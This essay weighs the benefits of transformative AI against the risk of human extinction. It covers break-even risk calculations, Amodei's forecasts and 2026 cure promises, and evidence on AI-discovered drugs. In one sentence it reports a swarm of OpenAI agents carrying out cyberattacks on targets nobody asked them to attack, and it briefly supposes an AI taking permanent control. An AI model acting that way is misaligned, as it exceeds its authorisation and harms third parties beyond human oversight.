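# Weighing the benefits of transformative AI against the risk of human extinction

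## What it takes to weigh benefits against extinction

Transformative AI means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as the industrial revolution's. People who look forward to it expect faster economic growth, cures for diseases and much longer lives. Some of the people building it also think it could kill everyone. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

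Whether risks of that size are worth taking depends on what people would get in return. Suppose an AI could double the remaining years of everyone alive, but might instead kill them all on the day it starts running. How high would the chance of extinction have to be to make running it a bad bargain?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought it might be as high as 0.02. This figure is hard to assess because answers to great questions and human deaths come in different units. Another person can share Aaronson's feeling or not, but has no calculation to check.

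### Four units

Weighing the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction requires measuring both in the same unit. People who have tried to do this have used lives, life-years, dollars or welfare.

The simplest method is to count lives, adding up the deaths that AI would prevent and comparing them with the deaths it might cause. But this gives as much credit for saving an 85-year-old as for saving a five-year-old, and medicine only postpones deaths.

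Counting life-years deals with that problem, since the child's rescue now counts for far more, but it ignores how good the years are. Health economists often multiply each year by a quality weight to get quality-adjusted life-years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does the same when he compares life before and after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Without a quality weight, a world that became ten times richer with no change in death rates would show no gain.

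Economic growth and better health can both be measured in dollars. Economists price longer life using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. These values come from small risks, and it isn't obvious that they apply to the death of everyone. Adding up dollars also ignores that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

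Economists who want to correct for that measure welfare. They choose a utility function, a formula that turns what a person consumes in a year into a number, and add up the numbers over years and people. This lets them compare richer lives with longer ones. But the answer depends on the shape of the formula, and nobody has observed people at the incomes that transformative AI might bring.

The formula also gives no weight to anything it leaves out. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that extinction would end human history and heritage as well as individual lives. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, acknowledges a related gap in his own welfare model. The model rates a certain loss of 10 percent of the population the same as a 10 percent chance of losing everyone, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of death either way. Many people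 feel that the second is worse, and Jones accepts that giving weight to this feeling could make the model more cautious.

### Break-even risk

The break-even risk is the extinction probability at which building AI and not building it come out equally good in a given model. It is easiest to see in life-years. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without AI, L₁ the number they have left if AI succeeds, and p the probability that everyone dies at launch. Failure leaves nobody any years, so the expected number with AI is (1 − p) × L₁. This is larger than L₀ when

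p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom puts L₀ at about 40 years for the world's present population. If successful AI raised this to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Doubling the 40 years to 80 gives 50 percent, and a tenfold rise to 400 gives 90 percent. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of the new figure to the old one, and no finite gain raises it to 100 percent. Quality of life counts in the same way. If the 80 years were also twice as good as today's, the ratio would be four to one and the break-even risk 75 percent.

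This sum compares having AI with never having it, which is a different choice from when to have the same AI. It also treats extinction as a one-time risk, whereas some models use a yearly rate. A risk of 1 percent a year accumulates to about 33 percent over 40 years.

Accepting the sum without qualification has a harder consequence too. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a follower of Bentham, who wants the greatest total happiness, should be neutral about risk to that total. Each round yields 1.02 Earths on average, so a risk-neutral player should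 never stop. After ten rounds the average is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything remains is roughly 1 in 840. Cowen (2024) returned to the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, when the judge in Bankman-Fried's fraud case described Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin" over life on earth.

### Risk aversion and the ceiling on utility

Most people don't maximize expected years of life, even for themselves. Bostrom gives the example of a coin flip that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you at once on tails. The flip doesn't change your expected years of life, but he thinks few people would take it, and that some would refuse even if they were also offered $10,000 or an extra year of life. They value the years they already expect more than the same number of years added at the end.

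Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption or extra years lose value as one has more. The standard formula, here for consumption c, is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with the logarithm of c taking its place when γ is exactly 1. At γ = 0 every unit counts the same. At γ = 1 an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and at γ = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

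Bostrom applies the formula to years of life, using values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35 from studies in health economics. With his middle value of 0.26, the break-even risk for doubling one's remaining years falls from 50 percent to about 40 percent. A person with that value would refuse a coin flip between dying and doubling their remaining years, but would still not be very cautious.

The choice of γ matters much more for consumption, where economists often use a value of 2 or more. This range can differ from the one for years because it describes what a person consumes in a year. When γ is above 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. At γ = 2 the formula becomes −1/c. If we set today's consumption to 1, utility is −1 today, −0.1 at ten times as much consumption and −0.01 at a hundred times, and it can never rise above zero. Utility is therefore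 bounded, meaning that even infinite consumption gives only a finite gain in welfare. When γ is below 1, utility rises without limit. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) also rises without limit, but slowly.

If being dead has a utility of zero, a formula that gives −1 for an ordinary life makes that life worse than death. Jones therefore adds a constant large enough to make life worth having, and when γ is above 1, utility can't rise above this constant. He sets its size using evidence on how people trade money against risk, which implies that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to the average American. At γ = 2, the constant is 7 and today's utility is 6, so infinite wealth would raise a person's utility only from 6 to 7.

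That is enough to calculate a break-even risk for wealth alone. The figures below use Jones's zero point and assume that consumption jumps once and stays at the new level, that lifespans don't change, and that consumption would stay at today's level without AI.

| Consumption if AI succeeds | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
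| 100 times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 8% |

Once γ reaches 2, nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold rise, so further rises barely change the break-even risk. Jones's break-even risks for unlimited wealth at γ of 2 and 3 are lower than those in the table because he assumes that people also grow richer without AI. At γ = 1, any risk short of certain death is acceptable in return for unlimited wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on values above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds a similar divide, in which a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, and only unbounded utility can reverse this preference.

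### Later years and future people

A discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future. At 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. People may care less about what comes later, which economists call pure time preference, or they may doubt they will live to enjoy it. In their paper on discounting, Growiec and Prettner show that for a purely selfish person the second reason alone gives a discount rate roughly equal to the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes plus the yearly chance of extinction. They also report that experiments on individuals give an average rate of about 33 percent a year, while models of whole economies typically use around 5 percent. Discounting matters for AI because a catastrophe would take away years that people were about to live, while most of the years gained would come late.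 Suppose again that AI doubles life expectancy from 40 years to 80, with a constant yearly chance of death in each case. At a discount rate ρ the break-even risk is 1 − (1/80 + ρ)/(1/40 + ρ), which is 50 percent with no discounting and about 23 percent at a rate of 3 percent.

Discounting looks much stranger across centuries. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today, as the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh observed in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

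The lecture also covers a choice about whose years count, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count. Extinction is still terrible under this view because it kills everyone alive, but the people who would have come later lose nothing, since they never exist. Bostrom adopts this view throughout his paper, and it allows him to treat the question like a patient's decision about dangerous surgery.

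On the total view, the welfare of everyone who might ever live counts, including people whose existence depends on the choice. If 8 billion people were alive at any one time for the next million years, they would live 25,000 times as many years as today's population has left. Suppose AI doubles the remaining years of people alive today, and later generations would get the same medicine even if we waited. The break-even risk for going ahead is then about 1 in 25,000, compared with 50 percent if only people alive today count. But the total view doesn't always favor caution. In an example from Jones, births are constant, there is no discounting, and AI doubles the lifespan of every future generation. A total utilitarian would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent, as would a single person counting only years, because the potential gain grows along with the potential loss. Leigh grants that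 the total view has difficulties of its own, but finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value.

### Extinction and other catastrophes

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, a term that covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Growiec and Prettner include futures in which people survive but can never escape a drastically worse condition. An AI that took permanent control and kept humans alive could cause such a future.

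Most of the models, including Jones's and Bostrom's, count only extinction. Bostrom suggests that this may overstate the danger, because an AI with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive. The tolerable chance of building one could then be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, and on his assumptions plausibly as high as 100 percent. That conclusion seems too quick, because survivors might live much worse lives than people do now, and a model whose only outcomes are success and death leaves out that loss. The survey median of 5 percent also can't go straight into a model that counts extinction alone, because the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

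## Optimistic essays that give no total: Amodei and others

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is one of the most detailed accounts of AI's benefits by someone building the technology. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The essay covers the five to ten years after such an AI arrives, assuming everything goes right.

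### What Amodei predicts

Amodei's central forecast is that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He bases this on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, arguably drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits progress, and guesses that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He is very skeptical of getting a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

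Amodei expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and prevent most genetic disease. He also expects them to be able to prevent Alzheimer's, though damage already done may be hard to reverse. He expects better treatment for heart disease and diabetes, and thinks most mental illness, including depression and schizophrenia, can probably be cured.

Amodei writes that reductions of 95 percent or more in both cancer deaths and new cases "seem possible". He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and that this pace would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. A century at that pace would cut the death rate by about 87 percent, and a 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years.

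He also expects the human lifespan to double to 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so he considers another doubling "on trend". The trend is weak support, because much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and slowing aging is a different problem. Amodei acknowledges the difference but still trusts the trend. He adds that scientists might succeed within the ten years without knowing it yet.

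Amodei is less sure about poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions could get in the way. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is 20 percent annual economic growth, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 per person, to China's current level (roughly $13,000) in five to ten years. If the population stayed the same size, 20 percent growth would take $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, but only to about $5,000 in five.

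### What he leaves out

Amodei gives no probability for any of these benefits and says he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic. He doesn't add up the lives, life-years or dollars, and he gives no probability of extinction to weigh against them. He hopes for gains in peace and democracy but doesn't estimate their size, since he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor either.

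Amodei calls his predictions guesses. He says he used no rigorous method to compile his list of diseases, and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He chose to be specific because he thinks a concrete picture helps discussion more than a heavily hedged one, and he would like experts in biology, economics and other fields to write a better version.

He also explains why he had said little about benefits before. One reason is that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists, and another is that he expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, unless the risks derail everything, while people can still do a lot to change the risks. If he is right, the best use of effort is to reduce the risks, whatever the size of the benefits. That may be good advice for Anthropic, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the risks are worth taking.

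### Promises of cures in 2026

In August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. He called "AI will cure cancer" a cliché that most people consider deceptive (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

Three months later he made a similar promise himself. In a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said he thought cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). As EconoTimes noted in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), the 2024 forecast depended on powerful AI arriving first and had a different goal for each disease.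 The dates roughly agree, since in 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which would have put the results between 2031 and 2036. By November 2026, though, his forecast for heart disease had changed from better treatment to disappearance.

Doctors objected quickly. Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, was among those who called the timeline impossible. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, argues that cancer is many diseases and will take more than a decade to eradicate, and calls a quick cure for mental illness a fantasy. Drug company executives made the narrower point that AI can't bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (2026).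 Amodei partly agrees. After the listing, he said that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time, though he expected AI to speed them up substantially, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026).

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made both smaller and larger claims that autumn. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, with testing and regulatory review still to come (EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026)). This claim was cautious, and The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) had already accused him of a U-turn on how soon health breakthroughs would come. In early November Altman criticized technology companies for selling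 their products with exaggerated promises such as an end to cancer, according to the Khabar agency's *Sam Altman Rejects AI Companies' Promises to Cure Cancer* (2026, in Arabic).

Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted major medical advances within 12 to 18 months and said AI could eventually make death a choice (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026).

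### Turning a claim into a number

Some of these claims are close to being estimates, while others would need a lot of work.

| Claim | Could become | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan doubles to 150 (Amodei) | Life-years | Probability, date, how much people who are already old would gain |
| Cancer deaths fall by 95 percent (Amodei) | Lives, then life-years | Probability, date, how long survivors live before something else kills them |
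| Most mental illness cured (Amodei) | Quality-adjusted life-years | Probability, date, how much better each patient's life becomes |
| 20 percent growth in poor countries (Amodei) | Dollars, then welfare | Probability, growth without AI, risk aversion (γ) |
| A treatment candidate within a couple of years (Altman) | Nothing yet | The disease, and the chance that the treatment works |
| Death becomes a choice (Brockman) | Life-years | Probability, date, deaths from accidents and violence |

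Converting any of these claims into a total takes five inputs: the probability that the claim comes true, when it does, how many people benefit, the share of the gain due to AI, and what would have happened anyway. The result can depend on these inputs as much as on the claim itself.

Amodei's forecast of a doubled lifespan is compatible with very different break-even risks, meaning the chance of extinction at which the expected gains and losses are equal. The following examples use invented inputs, count only years of life, and start from Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years. If everyone alive gained 75 extra years, the average would rise to 115 and the break-even risk would be 65 percent. If only half of them got the medicine, it would be 48 percent. If there were also only an even chance that the medicine worked, it would be 32 percent. If ordinary research would also have given everyone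 10 more years anyway, people would have 50 years to lose, anyone the AI medicine didn't help would still get the 10 years, and the break-even risk would be about 25 percent.

The date the medicine arrives matters because people who die before then gain nothing from it. The share of the gains due to AI is harder to settle, because AI that might kill everyone should get credit only for gains that safer tools couldn't have delivered. Amodei points to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can solve important problems in biology. But AlphaFold is a narrow tool, not the kind of AI that people fear could take over the world. If narrow tools could deliver half of the medical gains, only the other half would count in favor of accepting extinction risk.

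The missing numbers matter most for claims about escaping death altogether. A 1 percent chance of living another 4,000 years adds as much to a person's expected lifespan as a guaranteed 40 extra years. Anyone converting Brockman's remark into life-years could get almost any answer, depending on the probability they chose.

### Benefits and risks in Amodei's 2026 essays

Amodei turned to the risks in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI turning against people a real risk with a "measurable probability", but rejected the idea that it was inevitable or even probable. He thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully, and that a "hugely better" world would follow.

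Neither phrase comes with a number, and the number makes a large difference. Suppose failure meant extinction and people had 40 years left on average. If "good" odds meant a 60 percent chance of success, AI would have to raise the average to about 67 years to be worth the risk. At 99 percent, five extra months would be enough.

He also restated his growth forecast, writing that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible. In 2024 he had described 20 percent as a dream scenario for poor countries. He argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. If he is right, nobody can choose between AI and no AI, so a break-even risk for that choice has little practical use.

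In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation. He thinks AI's biggest humanitarian benefits will likely come from medicine, and notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. He wants regulators to approve drugs faster, for example by accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. He also wants safety testing to be mandatory for AI models and the government to be able to block dangerous releases, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft.

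This division lets him avoid saying how much extinction risk a cure for cancer would justify, because faster drug approval and stricter model testing can go ahead together. But blocking or delaying a powerful model also delays any medicines it would have helped to discover, and a regulator would then have to decide how long a delay was justified.

Amodei came closer to that decision in September, when he called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still thought AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but evidence about risk had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going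 seriously wrong.

That is a judgment about the harm done by delay. If AI would otherwise have cured most major diseases, people will die of those diseases during the extra year or two. Checking whether the delay is worthwhile would require estimating those deaths and how much the delay would reduce the risk.

### Are essays like these useful?

There are good reasons to describe benefits without totalling them. People need some idea of what they might gain before they can decide how much to risk, and Amodei argues that fear alone won't motivate them to cooperate. A detailed picture can also help scientists and funders choose what to work on, even if they don't know how many life-years the work would add. Amodei suggests, for instance, that the most important step towards longer lives may be a reliable way to measure aging, so that researchers don't have to wait decades to see whether a treatment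 works. A made-up probability could also mislead readers more than an honest guess that doesn't include one.

Readers can't weigh a benefit without a number against a risk that has one unless they supply the missing figures themselves, and an enthusiast and a skeptic will supply very different ones. This makes it easy for companies to exaggerate. Amodei wrote in 2024 that spending too much time "talking your book", meaning promoting one's own investments, was bad for the soul, but he made his boldest promise about cures while selling shares. He may believe it completely, but investors had no probability by which to judge how confident he was.

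Vague claims are also hard to check afterwards. Anyone could compare a forecast of a 95 percent fall in cancer death rates by November 2036 with death records, but "relics of the past" is much looser. If cancer deaths had halved by then, Amodei's supporters and critics could still disagree about whether he had been right.

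## How many lives faster medical research could save

A cure saves lives only once patients receive it, which usually takes more than a decade from the initial idea. Disagreements about AI and medicine are mostly about how much of that process AI can speed up.

### From an idea to a patient

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until it looks strong and safe enough to test. This takes 2.5 to 4 years by conventional methods, according to the drug company Insilico Medicine (2026). Researchers test the best compound on cells and animals, and if it passes, they start trials in people.

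The trials have three phases. The figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Phase | People | Main question | Typical length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
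| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering trials get through all three phases. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* gives a slightly higher figure, about 10 percent, for drugs that win approval. Fewer than 5 percent of cancer drugs get through, and their trials take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

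A drug that succeeds still needs a regulator's approval. The company then has to make it in large quantities, doctors have to prescribe it and somebody has to pay for it. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Need for NAMs* that one successful drug takes an average of more than 13 years and up to $6 billion, with roughly three quarters of the money spent on drugs that fail.

### Where AI saves time

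AI has clearly sped up the first step. Insilico, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, says it now takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a compound ready for formal safety testing, and that it makes only 60 to 200 molecules in the process. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that point "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

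Insilico's leading drug, rentosertib, is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software identified the target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019, and the company had a candidate drug roughly 18 months later, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The final trial began in September 2026. Insilico hopes for results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030.

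If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years to develop. Conventional methods would have taken one to two and a half years longer.

### What slows the rest

A trial can go only as fast as patients' bodies respond, however much computing power is available. Each patient in rentosertib's final trial takes the pill or a placebo for 52 weeks, because the disease damages the lungs slowly and doctors need time to see a difference. Amodei acknowledges that cell cultures can take weeks and animal experiments months. Studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades.

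Tests in animals and cells also poorly predict how drugs will affect people. Filipova and colleagues reviewed six decades of published figures and found that the failure rate for drugs entering trials stayed between 80 and 91 percent. About 77 percent of the failures had biological causes, such as a drug being toxic or not working, rather than commercial ones. The researchers also cite an estimate that animal tests catch only 19 percent of serious side effects in people. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal experiments, which gives them a reason to stress the tests' flaws, but the overall failure rate they report is similar to other estimates.

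AI could make better predictions if it had better data, but that data would have to come from people, and researchers collect much of it in trials. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes this as a feedback problem, in which AI needs rich results from small early trials before it can propose better drugs for later ones.

Finding patients for a trial can take longer than treating them. Rentosertib's final trial needs 320 patients from 47 hospitals in China, and treatment lasts one year. Insilico expects to finish enrolling patients in November 2028, after 26 months of recruiting, which is about one patient per hospital every four months. AI might help by searching medical records for people who qualify, but a doctor still has to find and persuade them. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, expects AI to help mostly with statistics and paperwork,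 not with running trials at hundreds of sites (reply to Primack and Rychlewski (2026), *AI is not yet driving drug development*).

Regulators affect the timeline more through the size and length of trials than through the final decision, for which Insilico has allowed six months. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials down, but he thinks most of the delay comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so a company needs a very large study to show that it is worth taking. Statistically, a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients.

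Amodei's example of a drug that works well is the mRNA vaccine for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. It's a favorable example because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could count infections within weeks. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to wait years for people to fall ill, however good the drug was.

The last limit is getting medicines to the people who need them. The World Health Organization estimates that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year and malaria about 600,000, although doctors can prevent and cure both. Most of these people needed a diagnosis, a clinic or a course of pills that already existed. Amodei argues that medicines, once developed, have an unusually good record of reaching people, at least compared with technologies such as nuclear power. That may be true of rich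 countries, but a new drug designed by AI will do little for people who can't get a cheap antibiotic.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, though people dispute which drugs count because a company might use AI for one step or for all of them. The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Its developer, Nimbus Therapeutics, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the company's head of research has declined to call zasocitinib the first AI drug. Practical Dermatology reports that in two final-stage trials with more than 1,800 patients in total, about 70 percent of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. The FDA should decide in early 2027. Psoriasis rarely kills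 anyone directly, so even a complete success would mostly improve lives rather than save them.

AI supplied both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested it on 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Patients were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three doses (30 milligrams once a day, 30 twice a day or 60 once a day) for 12 weeks. By the end, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less. The result is promising, but the trial was mainly designed to check safety and had only about 18 people in each group. Effects seen in small trials often shrink in larger ones.

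Generate Biomedicines is running two final-stage (phase 3) trials of an antibody for severe asthma that it says it optimized using AI. Each should enroll 786 people, with results due around the end of 2028. Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets in each patient's tumor for a personalized cancer treatment, which is also in a phase 3 trial. Primack and Rychlewski consider this the most notable late-stage use of AI, though they note that it is more about decisions for individual patients than about inventing drugs.

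Other AI-discovered drugs have had poor results. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, and BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed.

The best available count of overall success rates is by Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at 75 drugs that AI-focused companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes their results. Of the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 87 percent. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is about normal for the industry.

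Published phase 1 success rates for ordinary drugs range from 40 to 70 percent. If AI drugs kept their phase 1 advantage and did no better afterwards, about 1.25 to 2 times as many would reach approval. But the advantage may not be real. Bender and colleagues point out that most AI drugs aim at well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The phase 2 sample is too small to settle much, since 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

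The difference between the phases makes sense. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, and there is no sign so far that AI predicts this better than people do.

All this evidence comes from AI systems far weaker than those of 2026, since Insilico chose its target in 2019 and Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020. Trials are so slow that drugs found by today's models won't produce comparable results until the 2030s.

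### Amodei's limits and his reply

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do. The first is the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and people. The second is missing data. His example is particle physics, where brilliant researchers can't choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. The third is that some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws on trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is the laws of physics, which can't be changed.

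He replies that most of these limits weaken over time. AI might develop a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or build the instrument that collects the missing data. It might help to reform the trial system, or make human trials cheaper because researchers could predict their results more accurately. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and then to get around the obstacles, though never completely.

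The AI he has in mind is a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods, with many copies working at once. He thinks skeptics instead picture a program that analyzes data somebody else has collected. With virtual biologists, a drug that worked very well could go from start to finish in about a year, and researchers could develop hundreds in parallel.

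### A worked estimate for cancer

The number of deaths a faster cure would prevent is roughly

yearly deaths × share the treatment averts × years it arrives early × share of patients reached.

The third term is there because people would probably have found the same treatment eventually. AI gets credit only for the deaths in between.

Cancer causes close to 10 million deaths a year, according to *Exploring Artificial Intelligence's Potential to Enhance Conventional Anticancer Drug Development*. That is about one death in six. For a cautious estimate, suppose that AI brings forward treatments that avert 10 percent of those deaths, which is about five years of progress at the recent rate of 2 percent a year. Suppose also that the treatments arrive two years early, in line with the time AI saved on rentosertib, and reach a quarter of patients.

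An optimistic estimate uses Amodei's figures of a 95 percent cut in cancer deaths and a century of progress in ten years. If that progress would otherwise have come evenly, a treatment due in 50 years would arrive in five, and the average treatment would come 45 years early. The estimate also assumes that treatments reach three quarters of patients. The shares of patients reached are guesses in both estimates.

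| Inputs | Share averted | Years early | Share reached | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 2 | 25% | 500,000 |
| Cautious, but reaching more patients | 10% | 2 | 75% | 1.5 million |
| Cautious, but with better treatments | 95% | 2 | 25% | 4.75 million |
| Cautious, but much earlier | 10% | 45 | 25% | 11.25 million |
| Optimistic | 95% | 45 | 75% | About 320 million |

The optimistic total is about 640 times the cautious one. The larger number of years multiplies the total by 22.5, better treatments by 9.5, and wider reach by 3.

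These totals would be higher if cancer became more common, as forecasters expect. They also leave out every other disease, and heart and circulatory disease alone kills about twice as many people as cancer. But everyone saved from cancer eventually dies of something else.

Even the optimistic total is small next to extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people. If we count only lives, saving 320 million people from cancer would justify about a 4 percent risk of extinction, and the cautious total would justify about 1 in 16,000. If each person saved lived another 10 years, while the average person lost 40 years to extinction, the 4 percent would fall to about 1 percent. To justify much larger risks, an estimate has to include gains against nearly all causes of death, including aging.

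### A few years early, or decades?

One reason to expect a small number of lives saved is that new drug approvals per billion dollars of research, after inflation, have fallen about 80-fold since 1950, even though researchers gained many powerful new tools. AI may also fail to reverse the decline. A 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called its clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". One of the paper's authors, writing in the Timmerman Report, asks why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in the productivity statistics. The same author argues that AlphaFold succeeded because the data on protein structures suited AI unusually well, and that most of what determines whether a drug helps patients lacks such suitable data.

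Santoro (2026) adds that finding molecules was never the expensive part of making a medicine or the part most likely to fail. Even if AI found them instantly, it would save at most the four years this step now takes. Changing 45 years to 4 in the optimistic row cuts the total from 320 million to less than 30 million. If somebody identified a new target today and moved at rentosertib's pace, patients would get the drug in 2037.

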